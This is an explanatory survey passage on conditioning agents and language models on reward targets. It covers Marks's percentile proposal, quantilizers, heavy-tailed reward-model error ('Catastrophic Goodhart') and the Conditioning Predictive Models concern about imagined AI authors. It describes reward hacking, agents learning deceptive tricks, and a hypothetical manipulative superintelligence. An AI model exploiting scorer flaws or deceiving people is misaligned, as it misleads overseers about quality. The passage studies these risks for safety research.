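Later in 2022, the researcher Sam Marks proposed using this loop to make agents safer. His starting point was that an agent trained to imitate people, then asked for a high reward, should behave like a person who does the task well. An agent that simply maximises reward may find something bizarre that the reward function happens to favour. But pure imitation stops at about the level of the best people, and online training might raise that limit without losing all of the safety. Marks described three ways to ask for a high reward:

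- **A fixed value.** The agent asks for a reward that its developers would be happy with, such as 100, and the request stays there as the agent improves.
- **A percentile.** The agent asks for, say, the 95th percentile of the rewards seen so far, and the target rises as they rise. Marks regarded this as a form of quantilizer and was most interested in this version.
- **An exponential weighting.** The agent favours each episode in proportion to exp(reward), so every extra point multiplies an episode's weight by about 2.7.

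The exponential weighting turns out to be the same as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the imitating agent produces episode τ, and let R(τ) be the episode's reward. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the distribution π that maximises

J(π) = E_π[R(τ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(τ) · log( π(τ) / π₀(τ) )

The first term is the average reward, and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the agent to its original behaviour. Now define the weighted distribution

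π\*(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp( R(τ)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives R(τ) = β · log( π\*(τ)/π₀(τ) ) + β · log Z. Putting this into J(π) leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every π. The KL term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best possible distribution. Marks's version has β = 1. (Quark's KL penalty runs in the other direction, from the original model to the new one, so this result doesn't apply to it.)

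A decision transformer can sample from π\* in two steps. It draws a return R with probability proportional to P(R) · exp(R/β), where P(R) is how often that return occurs under the original behaviour, and then conditions on that return. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (Tatematsu and Wachi, 2025) describes an earlier agent for many Atari games that chooses its targets in much this way. If its estimate of P(R) is accurate, the agent never targets a return missing from its data, because P(R) is zero for such returns. Even a very strong exponential weighting therefore keeps the target inside the training range, whereas Zheng and colleagues' fixed target was always outside it.

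Tomek Korbak, who later led the experiments with two preference tokens, pointed out that the equivalence is limited because it treats the agent as if it could choose whole episodes, including the parts that depend on luck. An agent that followed π\* in a game of chance would act as though the dice were certain to land in its favor. The problem doesn't arise for text, because a language model chooses every token itself.

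### Why a percentile might be safer

Suppose 90% of an agent's episodes are ordinary and earn 2, 9.9% are good and earn 5, and 0.1% exploit a bug in the reward function and earn 20. The 95th percentile is 5, so asking for that reward gives only good episodes. A quantilizer that samples from the whole top 5% uses the exploit 2% of the time. If episodes are weighted by exp(reward), exploit episodes get more than 99.99% of the weight.

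The last figure depends on the units. With β = 10, the exploit's share is only 0.6%, less than the quantilizer's. So exponential weighting isn't always the more dangerous choice, but developers have to set β correctly for a reward function whose flaws they may not know. A percentile depends only on the order of the rewards, so it makes no difference whether the exploit earns 20 or 20 million.

Marks also expected the imitating agent to have learned values that the reward function leaves out. If people never knock over vases in the recordings, the agent will rarely do so, even if the reward function ignores vases. He expected new behaviour to develop slowly, too. An agent that discovered a deceptive trick would use it only occasionally at first, because most of its data would still show honest behaviour, and people could penalise the trick before it became common.

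How quickly the exploit spreads depends partly on how much of the data is replaced at a time. If the quantilizer in the example replaces all its data after each round and learns the new data perfectly, the exploit's share goes from 0.1% to 2%, then 40%, then 100%. Marks suggested keeping a fixed share of human data, such as half. In the example, keeping half would lower the second-round share from 40% to 21%, but the exploit would still reach 100% in the third round. An online decision transformer replaces only one stored episode at a time, which leaves more chances to notice the change.

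### Objections and replies

Korbak's main objection was that a model can't improve by training on its own samples alone. On average, the training updates cancel out:

Σ p(x) · ∇ log p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = ∇1 = 0

Here p(x) is the model's probability of sample x, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the model. The probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Anything new must come from outside the model, through the rewards and the consequences of the agent's actions. Marks agreed and replied that his agent acts in a real environment, which supplies both.

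An experiment by Zheng and colleagues fits this argument. When they left out the relabelling, each new episode kept the target the agent had just been following, so training mostly taught the agent to repeat what it already did under that target. Its return on Hopper soon levelled off well below the normal version's.

Another objection was that a network trained by gradient updates has no access to the distribution of its past rewards, so it can't target a percentile of them. Marks answered that a program computes the percentile from the stored episodes and passes it to the agent as a number. He added that the agent learns to imitate past episodes that earned the requested reward, rather than to plan how to earn it.

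Marks himself raised the most serious difficulty. After enough online training, most of the agent's data come from its own behaviour. If breaking vases or deceiving people earned high rewards, the agent could come to treat such behaviour as normal and desirable, and keep imitating it. Marks hoped human feedback would catch this early, but conceded that bad behaviour might appear suddenly because it might differ only slightly from good behaviour.

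### Targets far above the usual return

Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024) argue in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* that a target far above the agent's expected return hampers online training. A decision transformer learns which action goes with a given return, but to improve from poor data, it needs to learn how changing the action would change the return.

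Their smallest example has a single action, a number a from −1 to 1. The reward is (a + 1)² when a is at most 0 and 1 − 2a when a is above 0, so the best action is 0, which earns 1. The recorded actions are near the two ends, where rewards are low. An online decision transformer asked for a reward of 1 never found the peak, because its data contained no rewards close to 1. A standard method with a learned value function found it quickly. Such a function can assign a slightly higher value to −0.90 than to −0.95, and that difference is enough to move the agent toward the peak.

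The general argument starts from Brandfonbrener and colleagues' limit on an agent's shortfall, which grows as α, the share of recorded behaviour with the requested return, shrinks. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/k² of episodes can have returns k or more standard deviations from the average. If returns average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, at most 4% of episodes can earn 200 or more, and at most 1% can earn 300 or more. So 1/α is at least 25 for a target of 200 and at least 100 for a target of 300. Yan and colleagues prove that 1/α grows at least as fast as the square of the target when returns take discrete values, and at least as fast as its 1.5th power in a smooth continuous case.

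Their conclusion that the achieved return must fall as the target rises goes further than the proof, because a weaker guarantee allows a large shortfall but doesn't cause one. The limit is tight, meaning that some environments reach it, but Hopper doesn't seem to be one of them, since its achieved return stayed flat over a wide range of excessive targets.

Their remedy keeps the high target and adds a second training signal from TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm. TD3 trains two Q-functions and relies on the lower estimate when training them, to avoid optimism. During online training, the agent minimises

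loss = (chosen action − recorded action)² − 0.1 · Q(state, chosen action)

The first part is the usual imitation, and the second pushes each action towards a higher estimated reward. The table shows average final scores for the plain online decision transformer, the same network trained online with TD3 alone, and the combination.

| Tasks | Online decision transformer | TD3 alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
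| Four robots, recordings of random actions | 17.6 | 69.4 | 66.3 |
| Four robots, medium and medium-replay data | 73.9 | 96.8 | 99.4 |
| Robot hand (pen, hammer, door, ball) | 38.7 | 31.9 | 87.8 |
| Four-legged robot in mazes | 2.7 | 19.4 | 62.1 |

The plain version did worst by a wide margin when it started from random actions, as the argument predicts. On the walking robots, TD3 alone did about as well as the combination, so imitating past episodes added little. On the robot hand, TD3 alone lost much of what the agent had learned from the recordings, and imitation prevented that. In the two largest mazes, the combination scored zero, while IQL scored 51.4 and 70.6.

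Agents that started from the random Hopper data also achieved returns far above the original training range. According to Yan and colleagues, those recordings averaged 1.2, with a standard deviation of 1.2. After online training, the plain online decision transformer scored 29.1 and the combination scored 76.1. The agents scored only about 2 before online training, so it was the new data that made these returns possible.

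If an excessive target were the whole problem, a lower one that rises gradually should help. Yan and colleagues tested this on the robot hand with

target after N episodes = final target − 0.99ᴺ · (final target − average return in the data)

Raising the target this way didn't work, probably because random exploration was too weak for such hard tasks. But the formula closes half of the gap after 69 episodes and 99% of it after 459, whether or not the agent has improved. A percentile target would have risen only as the agent's scores improved, so this failure is little evidence against using percentiles.

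### Results from 2025 and 2026

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of loop, run indefinitely, reaches optimal behaviour in environments without randomness. With a little randomness, behaviour stays close to optimal under certain conditions, but outside those conditions a tiny change in the environment can change the result abruptly. The proofs cover small environments with exact learning and unlimited data, so they leave out the generalisation that a neural network relies on when its target score is higher than any in its data.

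Tatematsu and Wachi found a fault in the exponential weighting used to set targets for agents that play many games. The formula compares every return with the highest return in any game, and in some games no recorded episode comes near it. They instead calculate, for each game, what fraction of the episodes with a given return came from expert play. In the game Amidar, this fraction peaked at a middling return. They report better play across a range of Atari games without retraining. However, their method uses fixed recordings and keeps targets close to returns that experts have earned.

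In *Reinformer*, a network predicts the target, and *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) calls this more practical than setting the target by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes choosing a target as "not trivial", because a low target can lead the agent to imitate mediocre episodes and a high one can take it outside its training data.

The best recent scores come from agents for which the target hardly matters. Luo and Zhu (2026), in *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*, kept a fixed high target but dropped imitation and relabelling. They used PPO and GRPO, which compare an action's probability before and after each update, a comparison that is valid only if the target stays the same. If the agent acted on a target of 7,200 and relabelling changes it to 2,500, the calculation uses the action's probability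 under a target the agent never received. With relabelling, the GRPO agent improved briefly on Hopper before collapsing, and it learned nothing on the door-opening task.

| Tasks | Online decision transformer | With TD3 | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three robots, recordings of random actions | 20.1 | 82.3 | 107.7 | 106.7 |
| Three robots, medium and medium-replay data | 85.1 | 111.2 | 116.7 | 129.6 |
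| Robot hand (pen, hammer, door) | 8.1 | 97.9 | 65.2 | 109.2 |
| Four-legged robot in simple mazes | 76.5 | 99.5 | 23.5 | 96.9 |

These are averages over three runs per dataset. PPO and GRPO needed far fewer training updates than the other two methods, but several to tens of times more play. Since each GRPO or PPO agent always starts from the same target and trains directly on reward, the target no longer selects among behaviours in the data. This is ordinary reinforcement learning starting from an imitating agent, which Marks had expected to improve performance and probably ruin the safety advantages. GRPO includes a KL penalty, but Luo and Zhu replaced the reference agent after every four updates, so the penalty slows the agent's drift but doesn't keep it close to the original recordings.

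### The experiments Marks proposed

Marks wanted to compare online imitation, especially with a percentile target, against other reinforcement learning methods and against fine-tuning with a KL penalty. He listed several tests:

- In small grid worlds, people would demonstrate a task properly, for example by watering tomatoes instead of putting a bucket over the agent's head so that every tomato looks watered. Researchers would then see which bad behaviours emerged online, and whether they emerged suddenly or hesitantly.
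- In text summarisation, the agent would train against a fixed reward model. Earlier work had shown that pushing hard against such a model produces summaries people dislike, and the test would measure how soon this happened.
- In the Atari game Qbert, researchers would check whether the agent found a known bug that gives unlimited points, and how quickly it came to rely on it.
- To measure the cost in performance, they would repeat the online decision transformer experiments with longer online training, and see whether an agent could surpass people at Atari.

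No published study appears to have run the safety tests. The work since 2022 covers part of the last item, because both Yan and colleagues and Luo and Zhu trained online for longer than Zheng and colleagues' 200,000 steps or recommended schedules. But they used fixed targets and reported returns, not unwanted behaviour. Among these studies, only Zheng and colleagues' includes percentile runs. Those were on Hopper, where we would also expect a more cautious agent to get a lower return. Researchers would need a task with a known flaw in its reward, such as Qbert, to find out whether the caution makes the agent safer.

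## What an extreme score selects for

Marks wanted to run his safety tests because the highest rewards can come from flaws in the reward function. Text scorers have flaws too, so a model asked for an extreme score might not write better text, even if it followed every request exactly. It would write text that the scorer rates that highly, which could be either excellent or overrated.

### Quality plus error

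Suppose a text's score is its quality plus the scorer's error, and that both are independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a text scores 6 and has quality q, the error must be 6 − q. The probability density of each combination is proportional to

exp(−q²/2) · exp(−(6 − q)²/2) = exp(−9) · exp(−(q − 3)²)

This is symmetrical around q = 3, so the expected quality and the expected error are both 3. A text with a quality of 6 and no error would get the same score, but it is about 8,000 times less likely than a text with 3 of each, because one extreme value is much rarer than two fairly high ones.

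A quality of 3 is still excellent, since only about one text in 740 is that good. If the errors have a different spread from the quality, the general formula is

expected quality = score · (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If errors are twice as spread out as quality, a score of 6 implies an expected quality of only 1.2, one fifth of the score. With normal errors, that fraction is the same at every score, so a higher score always means better text on average.

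### Heavy-tailed errors

That changes if very large errors are more common. For example, the errors might follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose density is proportional to (1 + e²/3)⁻². This distribution resembles a normal distribution in the middle, but an error of 7 is 56% as common as an error of 6. If the errors were normal, it would be 0.15% as common.

| Score | Expected quality, normal errors | Expected quality, heavy-tailed errors |
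|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.04 |

At first a higher score still means better text. Above about 4, a larger error becomes a much likelier explanation for each extra point than higher quality, and expected quality falls back towards the average of 0. (The heavy-tailed errors also have a larger variance, 3 instead of 1. Normal errors with a variance of 3 would give an expected quality of a quarter of the score, which still rises without limit.)

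Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They assume that error and quality are independent, that the error is heavy-tailed, and that the tail of the quality distribution is sufficiently lighter. Then

E[quality | score ≥ t] → E[quality] as t → ∞

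So the highest-scoring texts are no better on average than texts chosen without looking at the score. There is also a proof that if the tail of the errors falls off faster than any exponential, expected quality rises without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit.

The paper grew out of a blog post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, which covers the case where quality and error have equally heavy tails. A very high score then comes almost entirely from one of the two, each equally likely, so the user gets either a superb text or one whose score is far too high.

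Many scorers have a top mark, so their errors can't be arbitrarily large and these limits don't apply directly. But rare errors can still account for most top marks. Suppose one answer in 10,000 deserves a 10. If the scorer gives a 10 to every such answer and to one in 1,000 of the others, only 9% of the answers that score 10 deserve it.

### Evidence from real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two open reward models have heavy tails. They had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts and scored them with Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The scores were roughly normal. They also scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with Starling and a smaller reward model. The smaller model's scores were roughly normal, but the result for Starling was ambiguous.

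Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored 2.24, and the chance of Llama writing it was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. Using it for 1% of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03. This makes heavy tails less of a concern in these models, though a stronger search might have found worse cases.

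Light tails are not enough if error depends on quality. Suppose quality is standard normal, and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 2 for texts with quality between −1 and 1, but are zero for all other texts. A score of 6 then implies an expected quality of about 0.4. If the same errors affected every text, it would imply 1.2. Making the scorer perfect on the best texts has made a high score less informative, because those texts no longer get any lucky errors. As the score rises further, expected quality approaches 1 and stays there. (Kwa and colleagues, who devised the example, give the limit as 0, but the texts with quality close to 1 need the least error, so they end up dominating.)

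Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, made a related objection in a reply to the blog post. A scorer usually works on the ordinary cases it was designed for and fails on strange ones. An expert can judge an honest research proposal but could give a high rating to one written to manipulate its reader, whatever its merits. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further selection becomes useless, from a strong form, where it makes the outcome worse.

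Some evidence supports the strong form. In experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues, optimising hard against a reward model eventually lowered quality, as measured by a better scorer. Kwa and colleagues think the reward model's errors probably depended on quality, since independent light-tailed errors would not cause a decline.

### The cost of a request in bits

We can measure how demanding a request is without using the units of the score. If a fraction p of texts from the base distribution would satisfy it, the request requires log₂(1/p) bits of selection. Each extra bit halves the fraction of texts that qualify.

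| Condition | Share of base texts | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| In the top 10% | 1 in 10 | 3.3 |
| In the top 1% | 1 in 100 | 6.6 |
| Score of at least 6, with normal quality and errors | 1 in 90,000 | 16.5 |
| Better than the best of a million earlier texts | 1 in a million | 19.9 |

The last row assumes independent draws, so each of the million and one texts is equally likely to score highest.

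If a scorer measured quality without error, 16.5 bits would be enough to select for a quality of at least 4.2. With normally distributed errors, the same number of bits gives a quality of only about 3. Heavy-tailed errors make high scores more common but weaker evidence of quality. About one text in 180 then scores at least 6, so selecting for that score takes 7.5 bits, but most of the texts selected are ordinary ones with a large error.

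Bits also accumulate over repeated choices. Taking the better half 20 times in a row adds up to 20 bits if the choices are independent, though each step adds only one. A process that edits a text repeatedly can therefore reach an extreme score even if no one asked for one.

Conditioning on an event with probability p also moves the model by a KL divergence of exactly log(1/p), which is the same quantity in different units. But KL divergence is an average, so a general limit on it can still allow rare extremes. Suppose that in one text out of 1,000, a model draws only errors above 1,000 from the heavy-tailed distribution. This raises the average score by about 1.5 and leaves the other 999 texts unchanged, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.02 bits. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed scores, a model can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

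Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL limit with one on Rényi divergence:

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) · log Σ p(x)^α / p₀(x)^(α − 1)

Here p₀ is the original model, p is the new one, and α is greater than 1. A higher α gives more weight to texts whose probability has risen the most. With α = 2, this divergence is almost 10 bits for the change whose KL divergence was 0.02 bits. They proved that limiting this divergence also limits the average score under heavy-tailed errors. In their experiments, this limit kept the scores closer than a KL limit did to those of a better scorer.

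They also showed that the expected score of the best of n samples grows at most in proportion to (log n)^(1/θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. With θ = 1/2, going from a thousand samples to a million can quadruple the expected score. This bound limits how far the score can be inflated, but it doesn't make the selected text any better.

### Quantilizers and their cost bound

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed limiting selection directly with a quantilizer, which ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests using the actions a human might perform as the base distribution. For a language model, the actions can be whole texts.

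No text becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If c(x) is a cost that the score leaves out, and it is never negative, then

average cost under the quantilizer = Σ p_q(x) · c(x) ≤ Σ (p₀(x)/q) · c(x) = (1/q) · average cost under the base distribution

Choosing from the top 10% of base texts raises the average harm at most tenfold, and choosing from the top 1% raises it at most a hundredfold. In bits, a request that only one base text in 2^k satisfies is a k-bit request, and it raises the average harm by a factor of at most 2^k. If one base text in ten million would do serious harm, then at most one in 100,000 of the top 1% would.

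| Request | Upper limit on the chance of serious harm |
|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1 in a million |
| Top 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Top millionth | 1 in 10 |

If one base text in a million is harmful, the upper bound on the share of harmful texts in the top-scoring millionth is 100%, which gives no protection. The real share could be much lower, but it would reach 100% if the harmful texts were also the ones that score highest, as they might be if they exploit the scorer.

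The bound also may not hold for a request above the training range. It applies to texts sampled from the top of the base distribution, and a network that has never seen the requested score may do something else. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's result that a strategy using any action with zero probability in the demonstrations can perform arbitrarily badly, because the demonstrations contain no information about that action's hidden harm.

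The guarantee also requires a limit on how far the score can underestimate an action's true value. Without that limit, imitating the demonstrations is the only strategy with a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* explains that demonstrations can be trusted because teachers may forget to penalise some failures, but they shouldn't forget to penalise mistakes that they often make themselves.

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with flawed rewards. On Hopper, for example, the agent earned reward for leaning forward, though the real aim was to move forward without falling over. On all three tasks, quantilizers achieved more of the real aim than reinforcement learning agents that maximised the flawed reward. On Hopper, a quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of demonstrations also did clearly better than plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation on the other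 two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theoretical guarantee held.

### Choosing how high to ask

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, used this kind of reasoning to argue for conditioning over reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning optimizes for the highest available score, even if reaching it means exploiting the raters' biases. A model conditioned on a high score that people still reach regularly will sample from the many ordinary ways of earning it. Steiner also expected more varied outputs, because conditioning is meant to reproduce the whole distribution of texts with that score.

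The heavy-tailed example supports his advice. Expected quality peaks at a score between 3 and 4, and about one text in 20 scores above 3 and one in 50 above 4. A user who asks for a score in that range gets better text than one who asks for 6 or 100. With normal errors, the higher request would be better, so the advice is most useful when developers don't know how their scorer fails.

Steiner conceded that conditioning also exploits raters, and does so more as the requested score gets more extreme. He thought the problem was the highest-scoring behaviour itself, whichever method finds it. The discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* adds that in Gao and colleagues' experiments, quality declined about as much, relative to the gains, with conditioning as with reinforcement learning. Conditioning is therefore not inherently safer, but it has the practical advantage of letting the user request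 a moderate score. Steiner also expected some loss of performance, because learning to produce the right text for every score is harder than learning to produce high-scoring text.

Jeremy Gillen proposed a way to choose the limit. Developers first measure how reliable the scorer is on ordinary behaviour, for example by checking it against examples that they didn't use to train it. They then allow only as much selection as that reliability can support. A simple version, which Taylor had already worked out, starts from the average distance k between score and quality on base texts. By the same reasoning as the cost bound, the average distance within the top fraction q is at most k/q, so

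average quality ≥ average score − k/q

Suppose a scorer on a scale from 0 to 10 is off by 0.05 points on average, which would be very accurate.

| Texts used | Average score | Largest possible average error | Guaranteed average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 6.5 | 0.1 | 6.4 |
| Top 10% | 8.0 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Top 1% | 9.0 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Top 0.1% | 9.5 | 50 | None |

The top 10% has the best guarantee. A more accurate scorer would justify a narrower selection.

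Gillen's full version replaces k with a bound on how well a probability distribution over possible values predicts the true one. It then selects the behaviour with the best worst-case result among all the values consistent with that bound. The answer is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it leaves out the top of the distribution, where the estimates are too noisy. With numeric score labels, a user can easily do the same by asking for an 8 instead of a 9.

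The main practical weakness of the limit is that it reduces performance, so developers would always be tempted to relax it slightly. The scorer is also hard to check above the training range. Tests can measure how often it errs on ordinary text, and the factor 1/q is a worst-case allowance for everything rarer. For a one-in-a-million request, k would have to be below a millionth of a point to keep the possible error below one point.

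*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a related result for agents with limited information about their users' true aims. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect reward will cause a catastrophe unless the reward contains an enormous amount of information. If the agent's capabilities are restricted enough, however, a suitable reward containing only a few bits of information can still improve on current performance. This supports Gillen's general approach but doesn't determine which score developers should request.

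### What a high score implies about the author

A high score can also change what kind of author the model imitates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of the world that produced its training data. Given a prompt, the model infers what could have led to such a text and predicts what would come next. In the paper's chess example, an exceptionally strong game in 1990 was most likely played by human grandmasters, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game was almost certainly played by a computer.

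The same inference can apply to scores. Suppose AI systems wrote 1% of a corpus. If 5% of human texts and 10% of AI texts score 8, AI wrote about 2% of the texts that score 8. If one human text in a million and one AI text in a thousand score 10, AI wrote 91% of the texts that score 10. A request for a 10 is then mostly a request for AI writing.

Hubinger and colleagues worry that the imagined author could be a dangerous AI. Even a model that isn't especially capable could do harm by imitating a manipulative superintelligence as well as it can. They argue that a very unlikely request makes such an author more probable, because the model always gives some probability to such an AI already existing. If that probability is one in a million, a request with a one-in-a-million chance (about 20 bits) of being met in the ordinary way is at least as likely to be met through this AI's actions.

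This argument adds two assumptions to the chess example. The first is that an AI author would be malicious, although most of the highly rated AI text in a corpus may come from ordinary assistants. The second is that a superintelligence would arrange for the requested observation to occur. That is conceivable for a document claiming to solve a major research problem, which might influence its readers, but much less plausible for a top-scoring explanation of photosynthesis.

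Their direct evidence is also weak. One version of GPT-3.5 wrote an article about AI and attributed it to an AI writer at the end. The model's fine-tuning may have biased it towards calling itself an AI, and it named a different author when the question came at the start.

The argument fits score labels best when developers pretrain a model on web pages by many different authors and label each page with a quality score. If AI text is more common among the top scores, the model can learn that association without elaborate reasoning about the world. It might extend the trend above the training range, but only if it can interpret the label as a higher score, which it can't do with a blank control token.

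The argument is much weaker for Quark. The model itself wrote all the text in the pool, so a higher quantile token can't shift the likely author from a human to an AI. The argument doesn't apply at all to a small decision transformer trained only on robot movements, because it has learned nothing about authors.

A score label also differs from a claim within a document. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model may treat metadata as possibly false, or an unlikely prompt as fiction or a joke. When a program has scored every training text, a text labelled 5 really did get a 5, though it may not have deserved it. A model that predicts labelled text well will also learn what the scorer overrates, so the top label can be evidence of a skilled author, an AI author or an author who knows what the scorer rewards.

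The simplest remedy Hubinger and colleagues suggest is to try increasingly unlikely requests and stop when the results no longer improve, because going further adds risk without benefit. With score labels, a user could raise the requested score one step at a time and stop where quality levels off. The original scorer can't identify that point on its own, so the user would need human raters or a second scorer.
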